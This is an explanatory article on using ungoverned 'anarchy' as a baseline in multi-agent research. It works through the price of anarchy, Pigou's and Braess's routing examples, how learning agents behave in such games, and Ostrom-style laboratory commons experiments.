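# Anarchy as a baseline for multi-agent systems

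## What "anarchy" means in a multi-agent experiment

In research on multi-agent systems, anarchy, also called the ungoverned condition, means that several agents share an environment, each pursues its own reward, and no rule, authority or enforceable agreement binds any of them. An agent can be anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a driver picking a road, a volunteer in a laboratory game, a program that learns by trial and error, or a language model that writes out its next move. Computer scientists and economists mostly use anarchy as a baseline. They record how the group fares without governance, then add a ban, a tax, a vote or a ruler and measure what changes.

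Governance usually has drawbacks, so the size of the loss under anarchy helps to decide whether a rule is worth having. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), a paper on guiding drivers, considers the extreme case in which selfish route choice causes no loss, where theory might justify leaving the drivers alone. A researcher can also easily overstate the loss by picking agents that learn badly, or a game with an unusually harsh equilibrium. Almost any rule will look like an improvement on such a poor baseline.

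### Two farms and one well

Suppose two farms draw water from the same well. Every week, each farm pumps one or two loads. When both pump one load, each earns 6. If a farm pumps a second load, it adds 3 to that farm's income, but it also lowers the water level, which makes pumping harder and costs each farm 2. The table gives the weekly income of farm A, then of farm B.

| | B pumps one load | B pumps two loads |
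|---|---|---|
| **A pumps one load** | 6, 6 (total 12) | 4, 7 (total 11) |
| **A pumps two loads** | 7, 4 (total 11) | 5, 5 (total 10) |

The farms are the agents and their incomes are the rewards. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. "Always pump two" is a policy, and so is "pump one unless the neighbour pumped two last week". The well is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep users out and each farm's pumping leaves less water for the other. A farm's second load costs its neighbour 2. This is an externality, a cost that an agent imposes on someone else and that is not counted in its own reward.

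Because of the externality, each farm always gains by pumping a second load. It gets 7 instead of 6 if its neighbour pumps one load, and 5 instead of 4 if its neighbour pumps two. Both farms therefore pump two loads. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither farm can gain by changing its choice alone. The farms get 10 between them when they could have had 12, which makes the well a social dilemma. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines a social dilemma by two conditions. The best joint outcome must yield a strictly higher total than the equilibrium, and individual agents must have an incentive to abandon that outcome.

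All this holds for a single week. If the farms meet every week, each could pump one load until the other pumps two, and then pump two every week after that. A farm that breaks this pattern gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later week. If each week matters to the farm at least half as much as the week before, it gains nothing overall by breaking the pattern. Mutual restraint is then also an equilibrium, without outside enforcement, alongside the one in which both farms always pump two. So anarchy does not by definition mean ruin, and its outcome has to be investigated.

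Governance is any mechanism outside an agent's own choice that limits its actions or changes their consequences. A tax or fine leaves an action possible but makes it more expensive. A tax of 2 on the second load, for example, would make the pumping farm pay for the harm it does, and one load would become the better choice whatever the neighbour did. A hard restriction, such as a lock that stops the pump after one load, removes the action. The neighbour's threat to pump two loads in return is not governance, because it is part of the neighbour's own policy.

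### What is best, what is stable, what agents learn

A report that selfish agents "lost 20 per cent" under anarchy is hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes the researchers compared. There are three reference points. The *best joint outcome* is what a planner who controlled every agent would choose, which yields 12 a week at the well. The *selfish equilibrium* is where agents end up if each responds as well as possible to the others, which yields 10 in the single-week game. The *learned outcome* is what learners with limited experience actually reach, and it cannot be calculated from the table.

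Incentives cause the gap between the best joint outcome and the selfish equilibrium. Better learning does not close it, because a farm that perfectly understands the single-week game still pumps two loads. Any gap between the equilibrium and the learned outcome comes from the learning: too little experience, too much random experimentation, or a method that works poorly when neighbours are also changing their behaviour.

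Most experiments with artificial agents use independent learning, in which each agent improves its own policy from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this treatment is correct only while the other agents' policies stay fixed, so it fails when they are learning too. For example, a farm that pumps two loads while its neighbour pumps one records an income of 7. Once the neighbour also learns to pump two, the farm's income drops to 5, and its earlier record overstates what a second load will earn.

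Such errors can help the group. If the two farms by chance switch back and forth together, each gets 6 when it pumps one load and 5 when it pumps two, and may wrongly conclude that it does better by pumping less. Random experimenting also helps the group. If two farms have learned to pump two loads but choose at random in one week out of five, each will pump one load in a tenth of all weeks, and their total will average 10.2, slightly above the equilibrium total of 10.

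*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) measures the learned outcome with what it calls the Price of Learning. This is the expected cost of the agents' policies at a given moment, divided by the lowest cost of any joint choice, so researchers can track the loss of efficiency throughout training. The paper's commuters use Q-learning. Each keeps a running estimate of how good every route is, usually takes the one that looks best, and sometimes picks at random. The estimates settle, but not necessarily at a Nash equilibrium. Where they settle depends on the speed of learning, the amount of random choice and the shape of the network.

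The learning set-up alone can affect whether selfish agents cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) shows this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the well. Its agents adjust how readily they cooperate after a partner's cooperation or defection, always in the direction that raises their own payoff. Pairs of these learners converge to mutual defection. A larger population with varied learning rates can reach cooperation, after a phase in which forgiveness collapses, even though the agents are just as selfish and no rule has been added. A finding of defection between two identical learners is therefore a result about that set-up, and may not be due to the game alone.

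### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of the loss from incentives is the price of anarchy, the welfare of the best joint outcome divided by that of the worst Nash equilibrium. Welfare normally means the sum of the agents' rewards, so the price of anarchy for one week at the well is 12/10, or 1.2. When agents have costs instead of rewards, researchers invert the ratio. Either way, 1 means no loss and larger numbers mean greater loss.

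Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, introduced the ratio to ask how much performance the Internet loses because its users act selfishly without an authority to regulate them. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which assumes that something steers the agents towards it. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to measure the loss with no coordination at all, so they used the worst equilibrium instead. They called their measure the "coordination ratio", but the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) uses "price of anarchy", a term it traces to a 2001 paper by Papadimitriou.

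In their simplest example, two users each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical links. If each user flips a coin, neither can do better by changing alone, and the busier link carries 1.5 units on average. It would carry 1 if they took a link each, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. Taking a link each is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst, is 1. A convention about who uses which link would therefore eliminate the entire loss without changing anyone's incentives. The single-week game at the well has only one equilibrium, so both prices are the same, 1.2, and no convention will help.

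A price of anarchy above 1 can thus result from a failure to coordinate as well as from a temptation to be selfish. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* does not distinguish between these causes when it counts a Markov game (a repeated game in which actions also change the state of the world, such as the water level) as a social dilemma if its price of anarchy exceeds 1. The two-link game passes that test but fails the paper's own second condition, that someone must gain by leaving the best outcome. Many games have both problems. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) uses one with seven agents, each with three actions. It has three equilibria in which no agent randomises, all with different welfare, and the best joint outcome is not among them.

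Garrido-Merchán advises practitioners to compute the price of anarchy before they blame their training method. He calls a gap of that size between independent learners and a central planner "the system working as specified", and says only a larger gap points to a failure of learning. The advice works well for games with one equilibrium, but when there are several, learners can miss a much better equilibrium and still stay within the worst-case gap, so the comparison will not reveal the problem.

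Theorists often cannot calculate the price of anarchy for a particular system, so they prove an upper limit for a whole family of games instead. Some of these limits extend to no-regret learning, in which an agent's average reward approaches that of the best single fixed action in hindsight, even if the agents' behaviour never settles. The limits can be very loose. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that one common type of limit allows outcomes in which every agent at once does arbitrarily worse than it could have guaranteed itself, whatever the others did. The same paper proves that in the coin-flip equilibrium and its relatives in larger games, agents expect to do no better than they could guarantee themselves against opponents trying to hurt them. A user who flips a coin between two links expects a delay of 1.5, and would flip the same coin and expect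 the same delay if it were convinced that the other user was out to hurt it.

### Stability, equality and survival

Researchers call an outcome stable in three senses. Strategic stability means that no agent gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. Convergence means that the agents' policies stop changing as they learn. Survival means that the resource and the group last.

An outcome can have one kind of stability without the others. Suppose the well has a reserve of ten loads and rain adds two loads a week. Two farms can pump one load each per week indefinitely, but if they pump two each, they will use up the reserve in five weeks. This is true even if each week's choice was an equilibrium of the weekly game and their learning had converged on it long before. A claim that governance "stabilised" a system is therefore vague unless the author specifies which kind of stability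 improved.

Strategic stability also has a weaker, local version. An agent that learns by small adjustments may stop at a point where no small change would improve its outcome, although a large one would. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) distinguishes such points from true Nash equilibria, and dilemmas appear more or less common depending on which kind of stability is used. In its model, it is nearly universal for one locally stable outcome to be worse for the group than another. Only some settings of the model leave agents stuck at an inferior Nash equilibrium, which even a perfect reasoner could not escape by acting alone.

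Most experiments measure welfare as total reward, which depends on whose rewards are counted. Two firms that push up prices together raise their own total at their customers' expense. Experiments need a separate measure for equality, often the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between all pairs of agents' rewards divided by twice the mean reward. A coefficient of 0 means perfect equality. If farm A pumps two loads and farm B one, their incomes of 7 and 4 give a coefficient of about 0.14. If both pump two, it falls to 0, so the poorest outcome in the table is also perfectly equal. Michailidis and colleagues instead compare groups, using the difference in average travel cost between commuters who start from different places. For survival, researchers report the number of periods until the resource runs out, or the share of runs in which it lasts to the end.

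### What "ungoverned" leaves in place

The word "anarchy" owes much of its grim connotation to Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), the chapter *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature* describes the absolute liberty of people who are neither sovereigns nor subjects as "anarchy and the condition of war". Hobbes used this state of nature much as experimenters use a baseline, to work out what people would do to each other without a common power. In the part called *Of Man*, he writes that he believes "it was never generally so", but he did think it had real instances. *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* lists three from his text: the peoples he called savage in many places of America, civil war, and the armed posture of sovereigns towards one another.

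Experimental anarchy is much milder than Hobbes's natural condition, in which there is no property, "no mine and thine distinct" (*Leviathan*). At the well, a farm keeps whatever it pumps, and neither farm can steal the other's water or wreck its pump because the game contains no such actions. The environment's rules already do much of what a sovereign would do before anyone adds governance, so some state-of-nature experiments put robbery back in.

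Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, define the rules and governance of a group of artificial agents broadly: which actions the platform permits, what information agents can see, how it settles conflicts, and what happens after a violation. Every experiment fixes at least the permitted actions and the visible information, so no experiment is wholly ungoverned on this definition. A narrower usage, in which anarchy means the absence of any added mechanism that binds or sanctions agents, is more practical, but researchers who adopt it must state which rules remained. The agents must also have separate objectives. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a planner, an executor and a reviewer write software together. Because these agents share a single goal, there is no selfish behaviour for a rule to restrain.

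Agents under anarchy can often still communicate. Farms that can talk may promise each other to pump one load, but they are still under anarchy because nobody enforces the promise. Talking may still change what they do, so a baseline with communication is different from one without it.

Unlike a reinforcement learner that starts from random settings, a language model enters an experiment with existing habits. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing about fairness, bargaining and shared resources, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful and avoid harm. These dispositions remain even when the experimenter removes every outside rule, and the experimenter's instructions may also influence what the model does. If such agents conserve a shared resource, such as a well, the cause could be the game, the training or the wording of the prompt, and researchers need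 further experiments to tell which.

This sense of "anarchy" has little to do with anarchism, the family of political theories that reject the state and other coercive authority. Anarchists have generally expected people to create order through voluntary association, custom and mutual aid. An ungoverned baseline often leaves out the means of doing so, so a ruined well in a simulation is weak evidence against them. If the farms drew up a binding rota together, many anarchists would see it as their ideal, while an experimenter would record it as governance.

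## Drivers who each choose their own road

Theorists know more about how selfish agents behave in road traffic than in any other setting. Drivers who pick their own routes delay one another, none can hold the others to an agreement, and every delay is measured in minutes. Researchers can therefore calculate both the selfish equilibrium and the best joint outcome, and they have proved how much worse the equilibrium can be.

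### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. In a version with round numbers, 1,000 drivers have to get from one town to another. A wide road takes 1 minute however many drivers use it. A narrow road takes x/1,000 minutes when x drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, and it is faster whenever anyone stays off it. All 1,000 drivers therefore take it and spend 1 minute each, for a total of 1,000 driver-minutes. If a planner sent x drivers down the narrow road, the total would be x²/1,000 + (1,000 − x), which is lowest at x = 500. Half the drivers would then spend half a minute each and the other half a full minute each, for a total of 750 driver-minutes. The price of anarchy is 1,000/750, or 4/3. No driver does worse under the plan than under anarchy, since the slowest trip still takes 1 minute.

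The loss comes from an externality. When x drivers are on the narrow road, one more driver adds 1/1,000 of a minute to each of their trips. The total delay is x/1,000 of a minute, the same as the newcomer's own travel time. With 500 drivers on the road, another would spend half a minute and delay the others by half a minute in total, adding as much to the group's total travel time as if that driver had taken the wide road. Beyond 500, every extra driver adds more than the minute the wide road would have taken.

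A toll on the narrow road worth half a minute of a driver's time corrects this. With 500 drivers on that road, each drives for half a minute and pays a toll worth another half minute. The total is the same as on the wide road, so nobody gains by switching. With 600 drivers, the driving time and toll would add up to 1.1 minutes each, and some would leave. The toll produces the best split without a planner assigning drivers to roads.

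Whether anyone is better off depends on how the toll revenue is used. Until it is used, the drivers have gained nothing, because each still bears a combined time and toll cost of one minute. The gain of 250 driver-minutes is all in the revenue, from 500 tolls worth half a minute each. Economists usually treat a toll as a transfer from the drivers to whoever collects it, so they count only the 750 driver-minutes on the road as social cost. This is right if the collector returns the money or buys something worth as much. An equal rebate to all 1,000 drivers, whichever road they took, would reduce each driver's net cost to 0.75 minutes. If the collector wastes the money, the drivers have swapped 250 driver-minutes of congestion for an equal loss of income. Travel times improve by the same amount in both cases, so measuring them alone can't show whether anyone is better off.

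The planner in this example knows the delay on each road and how much drivers value their time. Real drivers differ in how much they value their time, and real delays are uncertain. This is one reason researchers have built regulators that use trial and error to learn which taxes and bans to impose, as a later section describes.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Pigou's drivers would benefit from any improvement to the narrow road. In other networks, a new road can make every driver's trip longer, an effect known as Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four drivers who travel from a start S to an end E through either A or B. The following delays reproduce the paper's totals. The roads from S to A and from B to E are narrow, and each takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars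 on it. The roads from A to E and from S to B are wide and always take 45 minutes.

Two drivers go each way, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver who was going through A can turn off there and finish on the narrow road from B, which now carries three cars. That trip takes 20 + 30 = 50 minutes, so the driver saves 15. The two drivers who were already using the road from B lose 10 minutes each. The group loses 5 minutes overall, but the driver who switches doesn't bear that loss.

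All four drivers have the same reason to take the shortcut. It lets them replace a wide road, which takes 45 minutes, with a narrow one that takes at most 40, so it is better whatever the others do. Once everyone uses it, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would take 85. The best joint outcome is still for nobody to use the shortcut, which gives 65-minute trips, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

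Closing the shortcut is a hard restriction, and it saves every driver 15 minutes without a toll or a rebate. The benefit depends on how many people are driving. The table shows the average trip time on the same roads with fewer cars.

| Drivers | Shortcut closed | Shortcut open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 61.7 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4 | 65 minutes | 80 minutes |

A permanent ban that helps at rush hour would therefore lengthen trips at night. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a network has the problem. Roads that only run side by side or one after another, as Pigou's do, never produce the paradox, because it requires a link that crosses between routes. Gemp and colleagues mention New York's decision in 2009 to close Broadway near Times Square to relieve congestion, but showing that a closure worked through Braess's mechanism would require knowing how drivers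 rerouted and what else had changed.

### How bad selfish routing can get

Roughgarden and Tardos (2002), in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, proved that no network has a higher price of anarchy than the 4/3 of Pigou's example if every road's delay rises in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the whole. The limit rises to 5/2 when each driver makes up a discrete unit of traffic, according to *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019). That paper also cites later work in which the limit falls back towards 4/3 as the number of drivers grows. The coin-flipping users on two identical links show the same trend. Their price of anarchy was 1.5 with two users and is 1 + 1/N with N users, so the loss for a thousand users is 0.1 per cent.

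A short argument proves the 4/3 limit. Suppose x drivers now use some road, the best plan would put y drivers there, and c(x) is the road's delay with x drivers on it. For straight-line delays,

y·c(x) ≤ y·c(y) + ¼·x·c(x).

The left side is the time the planned drivers would spend if they met today's delay. The inequality holds because xy is never more than y² + x²/4. Adding it up over all roads shows that, at today's delays, the best plan would take at most the best total time plus a quarter of the current total. At equilibrium every driver is already on the quickest route, so moving to the planned routes at today's delays would save no time. The current total is therefore at most the best total plus a quarter of itself, which makes it at most 4/3 of the best. Pigou's roads meet this limit exactly, since 1,000 = 750 + 250.

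Tim Roughgarden later called games with an inequality of this type "smooth". To test for smoothness, one adds up the cost each agent would bear if it alone switched to its part in the best plan. The game is smooth if this sum is at most λ times the cost of the best plan plus μ times the current cost, with μ below 1. The price of anarchy is then at most λ/(1 − μ). In the traffic example, λ is 1 and μ is ¼.

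The smoothness argument is useful because it barely relies on equilibrium. It requires only that drivers would not have saved time by sticking to their planned routes. No-regret learners satisfy this on average by definition, because in the long run they do about as well as they would have on any single route. Averaging the same inequality over all days shows that their average total travel time is again at most 4/3 of the best, plus a term that shrinks with their regret. Garrido-Merchán cautions that no-regret learners who play each other reach only *coarse correlated equilibria*, but the smoothness limit covers these too. In this weak form of equilibrium, no agent would gain by committing in advance to one action.

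The 4/3 limit fails when delays rise more steeply. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes (x/1,000)⁴ minutes. All 1,000 drivers still take it and still spend 1,000 driver-minutes, but the best plan puts about 669 of them there and needs only 465. The price of anarchy is 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power increases. (Resources that break down once too many agents use them are the subject of a later section.)

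Roughgarden and Tardos proved a different guarantee that holds even when delays rise steeply. Selfish drivers never spend more total time than twice as many drivers would spend under the best plan, as long as each road's delay has no sudden jumps and never falls as traffic grows. On the steep version of Pigou's roads, 1,000 selfish drivers spend 1,000 driver-minutes, while the best plan for 2,000 drivers takes about 1,465.

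This result supports adding capacity over regulation. In a data network where delays come from queues, it implies that doubling the capacity of every link helps at least as much as perfectly controlling traffic on the old links. On Pigou's original roads, doubling the capacity of the narrow one alone would cut its delay to x/2,000 minutes. All drivers would take it and spend 500 driver-minutes in total, compared with 750 under the ideal toll. The theorem doesn't justify building roads one at a time, however, because it applies to expanding every link. Braess's shortcut added a single link and made delays worse. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of drivers, but faster roads may attract more of them.

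Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2008), in *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, simulated traffic on the street networks of Boston, London and New York. Selfish drivers spent up to about 30 per cent more time travelling than they would have under the best routing, and closing certain streets would have shortened their trips. These results were calculated from assumed delays and assumed equilibrium behaviour. The ratio also changes with the volume of traffic, as Pigou's roads show. With 400 drivers, the best routing puts everyone on the narrow road, which they would choose anyway, so the price of anarchy is 1. It rises to 1.33 with 1,000 drivers and falls back to 1.14 with 2,000, because half of them would then take the wide road even without a planner.

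The ratio also depends on how much unavoidable driving the researcher includes. Gemp and colleagues show that adding the same constant to every agent's cost changes the price of anarchy but not the equilibria or the best outcome, and that a large enough constant brings the ratio as close to 1 as one likes. If Pigou's drivers all had to drive the same 9-minute stretch of motorway first, their price of anarchy would drop from 1.33 to 1.03, although selfish choice would still waste the same 250 driver-minutes. A percentage loss for a whole commute is therefore not comparable with one for a single junction, and it is safer to report the minutes lost as well.

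### Learners that never settle

According to the smoothness argument, no-regret learners will do nearly as well as agents at equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues tested this prediction in a case where it should easily hold. Their drivers choose between two roads whose delays are proportional to traffic. The selfish equilibrium is also the best joint outcome, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1.

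The drivers learn by *multiplicative weights*, a standard method in machine learning. Each driver assigns a probability to each road and chooses one at random using those probabilities. After each day, the method multiplies each road's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, where ε is the learning rate, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Slow roads lose probability, and they lose more if ε is large or the delays are long.

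If x is the share of drivers on the first road and b is its share at equilibrium, the next day's share is

x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b))).

The drivers' behaviour depends on a, which combines the total traffic with the learning rate. When the two roads are identical, b is one half, and the drivers converge to an even split as long as a is at most 8. Above 8, they overreact. For example, if a = 12 and 60 per cent of the drivers start on the first road, its share on the following days is 31, 81, 9 and 93 per cent. After that, about 93 per cent of the drivers take one road one day and the other the next, and their average cost is about 1.74 times the optimum. With more traffic, the average cost approaches twice the optimum, which is the maximum for these two roads.

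The daily swings cancel out over time, so each road carries half the traffic on average and has the same average delay. A researcher who looked only at long-run averages would conclude that the drivers had found the equilibrium. If the roads differ, cycles of every length appear as traffic grows and the system becomes mathematically chaotic, but the average share on each road is still exactly the equilibrium share.

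These drivers have regret, so their behavior doesn't contradict the theorem about no-regret learners. A driver who always took the same road would find it empty half the time and full half the time, and would do better than the drivers who keep joining the crowd. The regret persists because the learning rate is fixed. If the rate shrinks over time, multiplicative weights becomes a no-regret method and the 4/3 limit applies.

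Chotibut and colleagues reply that the limit may apply too late to matter. The guaranteed regret is proportional to the worst delay a driver could meet, which is enormous in a large city. If the worst possible jam on two roads lasts 100 minutes, the formula they use guarantees an average regret of 1 minute only after about 7,000 days, or 19 years of daily commuting. They also show that if traffic grows roughly with the square root of the number of days, the chaos continues forever even with a shrinking learning rate.

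How far this applies to real drivers depends mainly on whether they all react at once. In the basic model, every driver learns the delay on both roads each day and adjusts at the same speed. If a random tenth of the drivers adjusted each day, a linear approximation near the even split would put the threshold at 80 instead of 8, so staggered learning would raise the threshold without removing it. Vehicles that run the same routing software on the same live data are closer to the model than human commuters. Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a related method failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy choice.

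Other selfish learners do settle. In the experiments of Gemp and colleagues, four drivers on Braess's network adjusted their routes by gradient descent, taking small steps that reduced their own travel time, and converged to the 80-minute equilibrium. The Q-learning commuters that Michailidis and colleagues studied in 2026 also settled, though not always at an equilibrium. So the price of anarchy predicted the gradient learners' loss well, but for multiplicative weights above the threshold it could be off by a factor of two.

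### Drivers who share their delays

A toll or a road closure needs an authority that knows the network. Gemp and colleagues wanted to reduce the inefficiency without one. In their method, D3C, agents gradually change their objectives. Each agent divides its loss between itself and every other agent, in shares that add up to 1, then learns to minimise the sum of the shares it holds. If a driver assigns a tenth of its delay to each of three others, each of them has a small reason not to delay it. Since the shares add up to 1, the total loss that the agents minimise equals the total they actually incur, and the method needs no outside rewards.

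At first, agents keep 99 per cent of their own cost. An agent leaves its shares alone while its cost is falling and changes them when its cost rises, a rule the paper compares to "win-stay, lose-shift", a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers derive this rule from smoothness. An exact price of anarchy is too hard to compute during training, so they prove an upper limit on a local version of it, covering only the small step the agents are about to take. That limit depends mainly on how fast each agent's cost is rising. Agents that cannot calculate this directly try a random change in their shares for a while and move the opposite way if their costs went up.

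On Braess's network, drivers using D3C ended up close to the best outcome on average, where gradient descent had led to 80-minute trips. They also had shorter commutes on average across 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox. This requires a lot of sharing. A driver who takes the shortcut saves 15 minutes but adds a total of 20 minutes to the others' trips. If all four drivers use the same shares, each must give away more than 69 per cent of their delay before the shortcut stops being tempting, close to the 75 per cent of perfectly equal sharing.

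In *Cleanup*, a game in which five agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, D3C also affected who did the cleaning. Agents trained only to maximise the group's total always split into three that ate and two that cleaned. D3C agents took turns, and all five earned something.

D3C has no central planner, but its agents are no longer ungoverned in the sense used so far, because a designer has installed a rule that changes what each agent pursues, and the agents have to tell each other their true costs. A selfish driver might not choose to install this rule. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which they describe as showing that no mechanism can achieve full efficiency, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and incentives for honesty all at once. They guarantee only the balanced budget and try to approximate the other three.

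In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each agent can treat every other agent differently, agents that share do better than those that refuse. With three agents, for instance, each loses 2 if all are selfish. If two share and one refuses, the sharers lose 1.5 each and the refuser loses 2.5, because the sharers cooperate with each other but not with the refuser.

Drivers can't favour one another in this way, since a road is equally slow for everyone on it. Suppose three drivers on Braess's network minimise their combined travel time and the fourth remains selfish. The fourth takes the shortcut. The other three do best by sending one of their own along it too, which gives that driver and the selfish one 60 minutes each and the remaining two 75. The three cooperating drivers average 70 minutes, still better than the 80 of full anarchy, but the selfish driver's 60 is better than both their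 average and the 65 it would have had by cooperating.

### One driver who breaks the rule

Another way to do without a planner is to give every agent a learning rule that leads the group to the best outcome, even though each agent sees only its own actions and rewards. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, take one such rule and examine what happens when a single agent does not follow it.

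Under the rule, an agent is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its usual action and very rarely tries another. If its reward changes, it will probably become discontent. A discontent agent acts at random until it becomes content, which is more likely the higher its reward. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the probability of becoming content at a reward of u is ε^(1 − u), where ε is a small number.

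Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma with these rewards for agents 1 and 2:

| | 2 cooperates | 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **1 cooperates** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **1 defects** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

For the pair to settle, both agents must become content with the same outcome. If ε is 0.01, the chance of this in a single round is 1 in 100 at mutual cooperation, about 1 in 250 when one agent exploits the other, and about 1 in 1,600 at mutual defection. The chance rises with the total reward because multiplying the two agents' probabilities adds their exponents. Since all settled outcomes are about equally hard to leave, the pair spends nearly all its time at mutual cooperation in the long run if ε is small enough. Selfish incentives play no part in this, since the agents are following a rule.

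The guarantee disappears if agent 1 always cooperates. Agent 2 then learns that defection earns 0.8 instead of 0.5, and keeps defecting. Normally, an exploited partner who earns 0 hardly ever becomes content, which prevents the agents from settling on this outcome, but agent 1 never reacts. Total reward falls from 1 to 0.8 even though agent 1 plays its part in the best outcome. An agent that acts at random does more damage, because its partners never settle on any action.

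An agent that deviates out of self-interest can steer the group. If agent 1 follows the rule but is twice as hard to satisfy as agent 2, the pair settles on the outcome with the highest total reward, counting agent 1's reward twice. By that count, the outcome where agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates scores 1.6 and mutual cooperation scores 1.5, so agent 1 ends up with 0.8 and agent 2 with nothing. Shah and Marden also construct a different rule that gives its user the highest reward available anywhere in the game, as long as everyone else follows the original rule.

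Shah and Marden prove that the same weakness exists in every rule that uses only an agent's own actions and rewards and always finds the best outcome. A deviant can follow such a rule exactly but feed it false rewards, for example 0.9 in place of 0.8 and 0.02 in place of 0.5. The other agents see only their own rewards, so they cannot notice. The group then finds the outcome that would be best if the false rewards were true, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the one where the deviant exploits its partner.

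The theorem shows only that such a game exists for every rule, and there may be many games in which agents gain nothing by deviating. The rule's original guarantee is also limited to the very long run, and it requires that any subset of the agents can always affect somebody outside it. Pigou's roads don't meet this condition, because nothing anyone does can affect a driver on the wide road.

Braess's four drivers meet this condition. If they all follow the rule, in the long run they will spend almost all their time at the 65-minute split, without anyone having to close the shortcut. If one driver switches to the self-serving rule, that driver has the shortcut to itself and takes 50 minutes, while the other three average at least 71. Shah and Marden suggest that robust rules may need communication or coordination, which would at least let the other drivers find out who is on the shortcut.

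## People sharing a resource in the laboratory

Unlike drivers choosing a road, people who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal can usually talk to each other, and some can also punish each other. People have long disagreed about whether this is enough to protect the resource without an outside authority to enforce rules. Laboratory experiments have tested this with real people and real money.

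### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets all of the benefit but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals. "Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush," he wrote (in Teaching American History's *Reflections on the Commons*). Many policy analysts concluded that the users of a commons cannot save it themselves and that an outside authority has to impose rules. Hardin himself recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which leaves open the possibility that the users could agree on the rules themselves.

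The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career answering this argument. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) reviews field studies from many countries in which local users had set their own effective limits on use. A study of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found that crude systems built by farmers from mud, rock and sticks supported higher crop yields than concrete ones run by national agencies. Some governments made matters worse by nationalising forests and fisheries. They cancelled the legal standing of local rules but lacked the staff to enforce new ones, so in practice anyone could use the resource. Ostrom accepts that some commons continue to deteriorate, but argues that ruin is not inevitable.

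Researchers cannot tell from field cases which part of a local arrangement makes it succeed. Farmers who manage a canal well may talk, monitor each other and impose fines, and they may also have started with closer ties or a river that was easier to manage. In a laboratory, researchers can start without talking, monitoring or fines and add each one separately.

### Eight players and a shared market

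Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested agreements alone, sanctions alone, and both together. Their title is a reply to Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom's 1999 review describes the design and gives the yields used here, which come from a 1994 book by the same three researchers.

Eight people play together. In each round, everyone receives the same number of tokens, 10 in some sessions and 25 in others, and divides them between two markets. The first market pays 5 cents per token. The second is the commons. If the group puts X tokens into it, it returns

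23X − 0.25X²

cents in total, and players share this in proportion to the tokens they put in. (The review prints the second coefficient as 25, a slip for 0.25.) Each token in the commons therefore returns 23 − 0.25X cents, which falls as the group invests more. The experimenters told the players all this and gave them tables of returns, but never mentioned fish or timber.

Each token invested in the commons would have earned 5 cents in the other market, so a player who invests x tokens in the commons makes a net gain of x(18 − 0.25X). The group's net gain is X(18 − 0.25X), which reaches its maximum of 324 cents at X = 36.

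A selfish player stops earlier or later than that depending only on its own return. One more token brings in 18 − 0.25X, but it also lowers the return on each of the player's x tokens by 0.25. The player stops adding tokens when

18 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 0.

If all eight players choose the same x, then X = 8x and the equation becomes 18 = 2.25x. Each player therefore invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64. The group's net gain is 64 × 2 = 128 cents, or about 40 per cent of the maximum. At this equilibrium, an extra token would cost the other seven players a total of 14 cents, because each of their 56 tokens would return 0.25 cents less, but the investor does not take this loss into account.

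The same steps work for any number of players. With n players, each invests 72/(n + 1) tokens, and their total net gain is 1,296n/(n + 1)². Dividing the best gain of 324 by this gives a price of anarchy of

(n + 1)²/4n.

| Players | Tokens in the commons | Net gain in cents | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 324 | 1 |
| 2 | 48 | 288 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 64 | 128 | 2.53 |
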